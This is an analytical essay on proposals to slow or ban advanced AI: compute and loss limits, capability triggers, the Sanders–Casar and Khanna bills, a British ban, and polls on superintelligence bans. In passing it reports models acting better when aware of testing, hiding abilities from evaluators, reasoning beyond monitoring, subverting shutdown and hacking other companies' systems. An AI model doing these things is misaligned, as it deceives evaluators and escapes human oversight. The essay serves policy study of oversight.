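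A government could instead limit the computation a company devotes to research as a whole. Kaplan still thinks computation may be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computation that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. Serving customers and doing safety research would stay legal.

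Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", their term for runaway AI progress, by a year. This is a severe cut from the 64% that the company in their example starts with. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place. Their limit is harder to evade with a better algorithm than a cap on single runs would be, because the experiments that lead to the algorithm also count. But an auditor has to distinguish capability experiments from safety experiments, and some serve both purposes.

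### What Kaplan proposes to measure

OpenAI's chief scientist recommends a different measure, pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Companies would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not go past each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

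Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities to appear when OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the measure has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, roughly seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model, which leaves little time to agree on a limit.

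Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

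A developer could also make its loss look worse without losing much business, because customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be very capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and could therefore comply with the limit. To look worse on a test of the finished model's abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors. Even without cheating, losses are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict and lowers the loss.

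Kaplan still worries that companies would respond to a loss limit with heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and audited their behaviour. The smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, with lower scores meaning less misbehaviour. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining may let models do more reasoning without writing it down, where people cannot monitor it.

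Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track several other things alongside it:

- the finished model's score on a combined index of abilities
- its ability to escape monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people stay involved

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers part of this list, with figures on AI-led research, how agents are overseen and how computation is used. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would test the strongest unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve AI. This is also a trigger, although the ban it sets off is brief and covers only one use of the model.

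These measures are tools for pacing, and Kaplan does not present them as the terms of a legal ban. Lawmakers could still attach prohibitions to them, but would then have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results, for example when a model scores below the ability limit but AI leads most of the work on its successor.

### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | How early it acts | How clearly officials can check it | How much useful AI it catches |
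|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Before training starts | Clearly, while frontier models need thousands of chips | Every general model above the limit, harmless or not |
| Capability | Usually once a model exists | Poorly, because tests can miss abilities | Little if the ability is rare, a lot if ordinary coding depends on it |
| System properties | At the design stage, if officials can foresee how people will use the system | By judgement, with many borderline cases | General agents, but few narrow or passive systems |

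Of the three triggers, a compute cap is the best at acting early, because inspectors can estimate the size of a run before it begins. It also exempts most specialised AI. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. No model had reached 10²⁷ operations at the time, so AlphaFold must have used less than 10²², and Scher and colleagues would not require approval for it. But a cap does not distinguish a dangerous general model from a harmless one of the same size, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve.

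Capability triggers are the most closely tied to the danger. If AI research is the ability that matters, a rule about AI research will not go out of date when training gets cheaper. The main problem is checking whether a model has reached the threshold. In November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met its own threshold for accelerated research, while the company said only that it might soon. A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do. A capability rule can apply before training only if it requires developers to forecast what the model will be able to do, which companies cannot yet do reliably.

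Aguirre's three properties do not depend on the price of computation either, and they would allow more kinds of useful AI than a low cap would. The AI in a self-driving car, or an expert system that only answers questions, could stay legal at almost any size below the training cap. But the properties are a poor basis for an automatic prohibition because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a system is "general" or "passive".

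A regulator could use computation to decide whom to inspect and the other measures to decide what to forbid. Registration at 10²⁵ operations, for example, would alert the regulator to a developer before its model was finished, and tests for automated research could then determine whether the work may continue. The reporting threshold would still need to fall as algorithms improved, but a mistake in setting it would do less harm than a mistake in a ban. It makes sense to err on the low side, since requiring reports from some harmless projects is better than risking that a dangerous one goes unnoticed.

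## What would the bills of 2026 prohibit?

Two bills proposed by members of the US Congress in September 2026 would ban AI based on what it can do or does. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would temporarily ban AI that improves itself. The Sanders–Casar bill has the earlier trigger, although the bills' names suggest the opposite, and it probably covers the leading models already on the market.

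### How Sanders and Casar define superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would prohibit any system that meets either of two definitions. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, the first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

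The first definition is much closer to AGI than to superintelligence as the Statement defines it. A system only has to match people to meet the bill's definition, and Sanders and Casar do not specify whether they mean experts or average people. A model might draft contracts, keep accounts, write software and diagnose illness from a written description about as well as an ordinary professional, but much worse than the best lawyers, accountants, programmers and doctors. The Statement would allow this model, but the bill would probably ban it.

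Axios noted that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra. If Brockman was right that Astra might qualify as AGI, the ban on superintelligence could have covered it.

But descriptions of the threshold vary. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published on the same day as the summary, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". The Associated Press saw the bill before its release, and its report for ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. These may be loose paraphrases. If the bill does require a system to surpass humans, a model at human level would not meet this definition, though the threshold would still be well below the Statement's.

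The definition also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold, so a company cannot keep a model legal just by selling it without the tools that let it act. Aguirre's definition of autonomy closes the same loophole. But including easily modified systems also brings in weaker models, because developers can often improve a model's results substantially by connecting it to search, memory and other software.

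The phrase "match or exceed" had already appeared in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI. Its definition of superintelligence combines the phrase with long periods of autonomous work and the ability to self-modify. Sanders and Casar make the ability to self-modify a ground for prohibition by itself.

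### The precursor characteristics

That ground appears in a separate part of the bill, which contains its earlier trigger. Sanders and Casar define a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and they list six, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

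- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- giving people "uplift", or added help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, since Sanders's office named it in September as a reason to ban a system.

The ban on deployment includes use inside the company that built the model. A rule that covered only public release would still allow a company to use an unreleased model to automate the research for its next model.

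The word "possess" extends the ban beyond developers. A hospital that has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers possesses that model, unlike someone who uses a chatbot on a website. If the hospital's model had a listed characteristic, the hospital would break the law by keeping it. Even Scher and colleagues' strict agreement would let the hospital keep its model.

### Would the bill ban models already in use?

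Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November, argues that Sanders and Casar's bill would cover today's models. He cites the sponsors' own statement, made when they introduced the bill, that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

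Anthropic's Claude models are a good test case. By the company's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August. A defence lawyer could argue that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, from the first idea to the finished model, which Claude does not do alone. The lawyer would then have to address "greatly accelerate". If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then AI has raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times its previous level. Anthropic and outside experts have disagreed for months over whether the company has met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, even though that threshold includes a number, and a jury would have no number to define "greatly".

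Companies would find it harder to dispute that their models can hack, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems, as Sanders's office pointed out when it announced the bill. A company could argue that its model no longer "displays" this characteristic because safeguards now make it refuse, but that defence would hold only while the safeguards worked.

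Deception is the easiest criterion to meet. Any chatbot that can bluff in a card game or write a convincing scam email can deceive people, including models that are years old and far behind the frontier. A court could avoid banning such models by treating "could lead to" as a limit, so that only deception that might help produce superintelligence counted. A chatbot that bluffs at cards would then be legal, but developers would have to guess which other kinds of deception a court would count.

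Since one characteristic is enough, Schlangen seems to be right about the leading models, and the hacking provision is the strongest reason. Casar had partly answered this in September, when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. That may reassure a company whose AI only reads X-rays, but it does not help the makers of general models, which Schlangen has in mind.

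Sanders and Casar would have the planned federal agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. So they may expect companies to alter existing models instead of deleting them. But removing the ability to hack or to speed up AI research would probably also make a model worse at ordinary programming. The law would also need a grace period, because a company would still possess the forbidden model while altering it.

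### The pause and the penalties

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need final approval before releasing it to the public. The pause has no fixed length, so a slow start at the department would prolong it.

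The pause and the list of precursor characteristics are hard to reconcile. An approval system makes sense only if some advanced models can be legal. But a general model advanced enough to need approval would very likely have at least one listed characteristic, so the other part of the bill would ban its development. Either the department would have little to approve, or its officials would have to read the list narrowly. Congress could fix this by letting the department license a system that has a listed characteristic if its developer can keep it under control.

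A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its right to do business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Both penalties would also apply to attempts.

The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason points out. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk. Suppose an executive approves a large training run, hoping that the new model will be no better at AI research or hacking than the last one. The executive doesn't intend to create a forbidden system and can't be sure of creating one. But companies can't reliably forecast a model's abilities, and after the events of 2026 anyone running a frontier laboratory knows that the risk is high. The executive's safest course would be to cancel the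 run. The threat of prison would therefore make the ban work more like a ban on frontier training, even though it is worded as a capability trigger.

### Khanna's ban on self-improving AI

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban certain behaviour, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would ban abilities. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cites CNBC's report on the plan, which was based on a summary Khanna had shared. The act would ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that alter their main goals, containment or off switches without human direction. Both would stay illegal until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity.

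This rule would allow a model that could hack or deceive, so long as it didn't alter its own goals or controls. How the bill would affect research at a company like Anthropic depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. Claude does not improve itself on a strict reading, because people still direct the research. Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind prefers a looser reading, which includes any AI that helps to build its successors. The ban would then cover much of the leading laboratories' daily work.

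A harder case lies between the two. Suppose a team of AI agents proposes changes to a training method, runs the experiments overnight and picks the best result. In the morning, a manager reads a one-page report and approves the new model. The company could say the manager made the decision. If the law accepted a signature as human direction, almost any laboratory could comply without slowing down. Congress would need to define how much of the work people must do, or at least how much they must understand.

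The agency would license the training and deployment of models, so part of the bill would apply long before any model improved itself. Companies might need a licence even to keep offering the models they sell now. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for kill switches, closed test environments and "air gaps" that cut a system off from outside networks. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

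Resident auditors would help speed up detection. They could follow unreleased models week by week, whereas METR needed 11 weeks for a single assessment. An agency with licensing powers could act on the auditors' findings.

Khanna would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, logging, containment systems or kill switches, and on people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These offences are much easier to avoid than possessing a model with a precursor characteristic, because a company knows whether it has a licence. Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI that destroys civilian populations. This offence has the weakness Hernández found in bans defined by outcome, because nobody commits it until the harm is done.

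Khanna's condition for ending the ban is much easier to meet than the Statement's, because the agency that writes the rules would also make the decision. A president who wanted the ban lifted could appoint officials who would approve the activity, perhaps within one term. On the other hand, the agency could allow some carefully supervised self-improvement without another act of Congress.

Khanna said the bill drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not on what AI executives had asked for. The institute's draft agreement is far stricter, since its compute cap applies whether or not AI was involved in the research.

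### A "skinny" bill against recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill than the one he introduced with Sanders. The day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. According to Reason, he said in an interview released on 11 November that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract some Republican support. He seems to have a temporary ban in mind, since he said that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until people have better control.

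When the interviewer asked how this would work, Casar referred back to the bill with Sanders. That doesn't help much, because the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The simplest way to write the skinny bill would be to keep the first precursor characteristic and drop the rest of the list, along with the permanent ban on superintelligence, the general pause and perhaps the new department.

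A bill written that way would be shorter but not necessarily less restrictive. If it still banned possessing a model with "the capacity" to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, Claude might still be illegal. To leave today's products legal, the bill would have to ban the research activity instead of possession of the model. Companies could then keep their models and sell them as coding assistants, but could not let them run AI research without human direction.

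A ban on the activity would be harder to enforce than a ban on the models. Inspectors can find out that a company has a model, but they would need access to the laboratory to learn whether people or AI systems were choosing the experiments. If the skinny bill left out the department, prosecutors would have to rely largely on whistleblowers. Khanna's resident auditors would suit this kind of ban, but including them would add to the bill's provisions.

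Dropping the permanent ban on superintelligence would also leave a gap, because human researchers who used AI only as a tool could still build it legally, though they would probably take longer. A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has an earlier trigger, but it would only delay superintelligence, so it does not replace the permanent ban.

### The case for a British ban

Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that a bill from British lawmakers would, like its American counterpart, ban superintelligent AI. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, had argued for a British prohibition in June in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the defence think tank RUSI. He argues for the policy in general and does not discuss the clauses of a bill.

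Browne compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. According to Browne, leading AI scientists cannot offer similar reassurance, because nobody has a technical means of controlling AI more intelligent than people. A nuclear weapon also cannot copy itself or resist being switched off.

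Browne wants to prohibit AI that is "vastly more capable than humans across every domain" and able to evade human control. This threshold is at least as high as the Statement's, which Browne signed, and it would not cover any current model. The condition about control would cause problems in a statute, because a developer could claim that its system was not a superintelligence as long as it was still under human control, and officials might be unable to disprove this until the system escaped control.

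Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence development at home first, then build a coalition of states for a global ban. The domestic ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but a company could move a banned project abroad until other countries joined. Violations would be hard to detect even in Britain. Browne points out that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, can examine them only if companies agree. Because the ban would trigger so late and officials would have no power to inspect, they might first learn of a superintelligence from the company that built it.

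### How the proposals compare

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, has also moved towards regulating AI that is well short of superintelligence. On 4 December it published a proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, aimed at systems that can carry out cyberattacks, help to build chemical and biological weapons or evade human control. The act would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys these systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

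An even earlier trigger is the construction of data centres that house AI chips. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres to give Congress time to write safeguards (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The moratorium would limit the computation available for future models without regulating what any model does.

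| Proposal | Trigger | How long it lasts | Effect on models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar: ban on superintelligence | AI matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Permanently | Illegal if they count as AGI |
| Sanders–Casar: ban on precursors | AI has any one of six characteristics | No end date reported | The leading models are probably illegal, even to possess |
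| Sanders–Casar: pause | The law takes effect | Until the new department has rules and a review process | None from the pause itself |
| Khanna | AI improves itself, or changes its own goals or controls | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Mostly legal, perhaps with a licence |
| Casar's skinny bill | Recursive self-improvement | Until people have "better control" | Depends on whether it forbids the ability or the activity |
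| Browne's British ban | AI is vastly more capable than people in every domain and can evade control | Until there is scientific consensus and public consent, if it follows the Statement | None |
| Data-centre moratorium | Someone starts to build a new data centre | Until Congress adopts safeguards | None directly |

The precursor ban is stricter than a freeze on frontier AI, which would stop companies from training more capable models but let people keep the ones they have. Congress could bring the ban close to a freeze by exempting every model released before a set date. Hospitals and other businesses could then keep the AI they already use. The laboratories could too, so the exemption would have to forbid them from using exempt models to build successors.

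## Who supports a ban on superintelligence itself?

By late July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had collected 71,390 signatures on its Statement on Superintelligence, 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō. The list of signatories is more remarkable than the total, which is modest for an online petition.

Hardin's list of signatories includes the scientists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, and two Nobel laureates, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, prominent figures on the American right, signed the same statement as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, two evangelical leaders, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and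 the rapper will.i.am. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

In 2023 the center organised an earlier letter, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but none of them was among the signatories of the 2025 Statement when it came out. The 2023 letter didn't commit them to any specific action, whereas the 2025 Statement called for a law against something their companies were trying to build.

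The White House was also unsympathetic. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Yet one of the evangelical signatories, Johnnie Moore, was among Trump's earliest supporters, so the president's own camp is divided.

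British politicians are similarly split. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### The October 2025 poll

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description respondents read. The description defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", very close to the Statement's target. It mentioned both enormous benefits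 and extreme risks, and said that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

Bryson Gillette summarises the answers on how superhuman AI should be developed as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It should never be developed | 30% |
| It should be "developed only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
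| It should be developed through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The first two rows make up the 64% that the organisers quote. Both groups oppose developing superintelligence now, but the 34% want roughly what the Statement calls for, while the 30% want a permanent ban, as Sanders does. Hardin describes the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, but nearly half of them chose "never", and the other answer doesn't mention scientists.

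The organisers stretch another figure further. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Those 5% had chosen "as quickly as possible", while about another 11% were content with normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Tegmark used the 5% to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts that 11%, and everyone who was unsure, as opponents of a race.

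The institute's third headline figure is that 73% support "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, with 12% opposed. This question differs from the one about superhuman AI, and people who support slow development still want advanced AI to be developed.

Opposition to superhuman AI doesn't seem to come from ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% said superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the opponents were not heavy users of AI. More than a quarter had never used an AI tool, whereas 42% of those who wanted development to go ahead used one every day.

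### Later polls

Most later polls also come from organisations with an interest in the answer. *AI Principles* (2026), a survey linked to the Future of Life Institute, reports likely voters' views on a sentence that closely follows the Statement. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, had asked about Sanders and Casar's proposal. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again in late September 2026. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) describes an earlier British poll on "smarter-than-human" AI, which YouGov ran for ControlAI.

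| Poll | Respondents | What they supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, reported February 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" models | 60% |
| *AI Principles*, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support | 69% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% |
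| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |

The results are fairly consistent, given how much the questions differ, and support looks bipartisan. Data for Progress found support among 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, but its question combined a pause with a ban, so it's unclear which of the two people supported. Bryson Gillette's figure fell from 64% to 58% between its two surveys, but the firm asked a different question of a different population, so the fall doesn't show that opinion has softened. People can also oppose a company's plans without wanting a law against them.

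The February poll is the best indication of how firmly people hold this view. Only 45% agreed strongly, another 24% agreed somewhat, and 24% were not sure. Among the same voters, 69% agreed strongly that powerful AI must have a way for people to shut it down promptly, and 14% were unsure. An off switch is a familiar idea, but the pollsters had not defined superintelligence in any of the earlier questions, and many respondents may have been reluctant to ban something they couldn't picture.

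Requirements that stop short of a ban are more popular still. In the YouGov poll, 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, compared with 60% who wanted a ban. The gap was much smaller in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In that survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until a condition was met, which is easier to accept than a flat ban.

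Pollsters with no stake in the issue have found widespread worry about AI, but this does not necessarily mean people support a ban. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll from late September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. None of its questions mentioned superintelligence by name. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own, which is the concern a ban on superintelligence mainly addresses.

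All of these polls are from the United States or Britain, so they do not show what people think in China, whose government would have to join any global ban.

### Why an endpoint ban attracts such different people

A ban on superintelligence takes nothing away from people who use AI today, so someone who relies on a chatbot at work can sign the Statement without inconsistency. The organisers encourage this reading by opening their preamble with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring. Moore, the evangelical leader, wants companies to "rapidly develop" tools that cure diseases. The ban's immediate costs fall on the few companies that want to build superintelligence and on their investors.

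Supporters also don't have to agree on what is wrong with superintelligence. The preamble mentions economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and dignity, national security and extinction. Walter Kim, the other evangelical leader, warned against racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters", while Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was concerned about human rights. Bryson Gillette's poll asked about six risks, ranging from concentrated power to extinction, and between 61% and 66% of respondents thought each one was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

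Even rival governments might share an interest in an endpoint ban. Browne (2026) argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would end every state's sovereignty. That is true of an uncontrollable superintelligence, but a government that expects to control one will disagree.

The Statement also does not specify how a ban would be implemented. Its supporters include people who want a treaty, people who want a domestic licensing system, and presumably some who have never thought about enforcement. A clause about inspectors in laboratories or a new federal department would have given many of them a reason not to sign.

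### Do the supporters agree on what to forbid?

One objection is that the alliance is broad because its demand is vague, and the signatories' own explanations give this some support. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor, complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. These complaints are about chatbots and social media, which the Statement would leave legal. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote about AGI, and said that nobody should "unleash" it until its developers know it can't escape human control. Read literally, that could allow a company to build AGI and keep it in the laboratory.

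Others wanted a stricter text. One signatory argued online that the ban should also cover AGI, since a company with true AGI could turn it into superintelligence just by adding hardware. Another, who also wanted this earlier trigger, replied that there was probably not enough consensus for it and accepted a later one to keep the alliance together.

Ball, the policy writer who objected to the Statement, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which avoids the words "AGI" and "superintelligence". In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, he explained that it was very hard for so many authors to agree on what the words meant. The Statement's organisers supplied a definition, but it isn't binding, and the signatories' comments suggest that not all of them had it in mind.

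A vague petition can still show politicians that concern is widespread, but each signature is evidence only that the signer opposes superintelligence under present conditions, not that they would accept any particular law.

The polls have a related weakness, because they didn't tell respondents about the practical drawbacks of a ban. Respondents did consider the possible benefits of superhuman AI. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 58% thought the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Many people therefore saw what they might be giving up and still wanted to wait. But those benefits are hypothetical, and nobody asked these respondents to accept slower improvements to products they already use, or inspections of private data centres.

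Quinnipiac did mention a drawback in one question, and 86% of respondents said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is encouraging for campaigners, though a slowdown is a mild and abstract drawback. Wording can also have a large effect. The AI Policy Institute found that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how it framed the question.

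### Would a ban create a monopoly?

Ball's main argument against the ban is that Congress would have to define superintelligence in law, and he thinks any workable definition would cover systems that people want. He imagined a model that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up several sciences, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a model by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous. He feared that in practice regulators would allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too frightening.

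Ball then criticizes the condition for lifting the ban. He argues that scientists can't agree on the basis of speculation that a superintelligence is safe, so someone would have to build at least large parts of one and test it under restrictions. Since the ban would stop everyone else, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do this work. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a "global governmental cartel", which Ball thinks could be dangerous in itself. In an earlier exchange, he had said that he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the promise to allow it once it was safe.

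Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. He would regulate AI like medicines. Drug regulators make a company measure its drug's side effects and convince independent experts that the benefits justify them, without keeping a list of forbidden birth defects. An AI company would likewise have to show that its system won't escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Any company could apply, so there would be no monopoly, and the first to meet the standard would make a great deal of money.

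Ball doubted that the comparison with aviation works. Aviation regulators check that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent checks would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected a regulator with such broad powers to come under pressure from every industry that AI threatens, and eventually to refuse models because they might eliminate jobs. This is more plausible because some members of the alliance signed out of concern about jobs.

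Tegmark is more convincing than Ball about monopoly in general, since licensing doesn't have to favour one organisation. He is less convincing on how anyone would collect the evidence. His closest answer was a comparison with dangerous viruses, which scientists study in special facilities after getting approval. Several laboratories can hold that kind of approval, but they would still be doing what everyone else may not. Ball's idea of a single project also has a basis in an existing proposal, as ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would send all frontier development through one international body. The Statement itself makes no exception for a government project, so Ball's monopoly would arise only if a later law added one.

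Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban. It would also start much earlier, because Tegmark would apply his standards to any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", and by late 2026 that would include the leading models already on sale. The Statement was easy to sign because it left existing AI alone, and Tegmark's answer to the charge of vagueness gives that up.

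## Does support fall when the trigger moves earlier?

People who already use AI would give up nothing under the Statement. If that explains its popularity, support should fall when a proposal would stop the next generation of models or take away the current one. A pollster could test this directly by randomly dividing a large sample into three groups and asking, in otherwise identical wording, one group about banning superintelligence, another about banning AI that automates AI research and the third about halting the training of new models. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment like this. The available evidence is patchier: polls that differ in several ways at once, local votes on data centres, the sponsors of a few bills and a letter from people who build the technology.

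### Polls on pausing and slowing AI

The closest comparison comes from an October 2025 poll in which Bryson Gillette asked the same 2,000 people about both "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. Of these, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI for now, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI development until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute, 2025). About as many people supported the pause, even though it would start perhaps years before a ban on superhuman AI had any effect.

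Few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although the poll had told them that many researchers expect this. So fear of a short gap between the two probably isn't why most supporters wanted a pause. They may distrust powerful AI, whatever its exact level. If so, a typical respondent would care very little about the choice of trigger, even though it matters a great deal legally.

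The wording probably raised support for the pause. "Advanced AI" sounds remote from the chatbot on someone's phone, and "until safety is proven" makes the pause sound like a wait for something reasonable. Respondents might answer differently if asked about going several years without any new version of ChatGPT.

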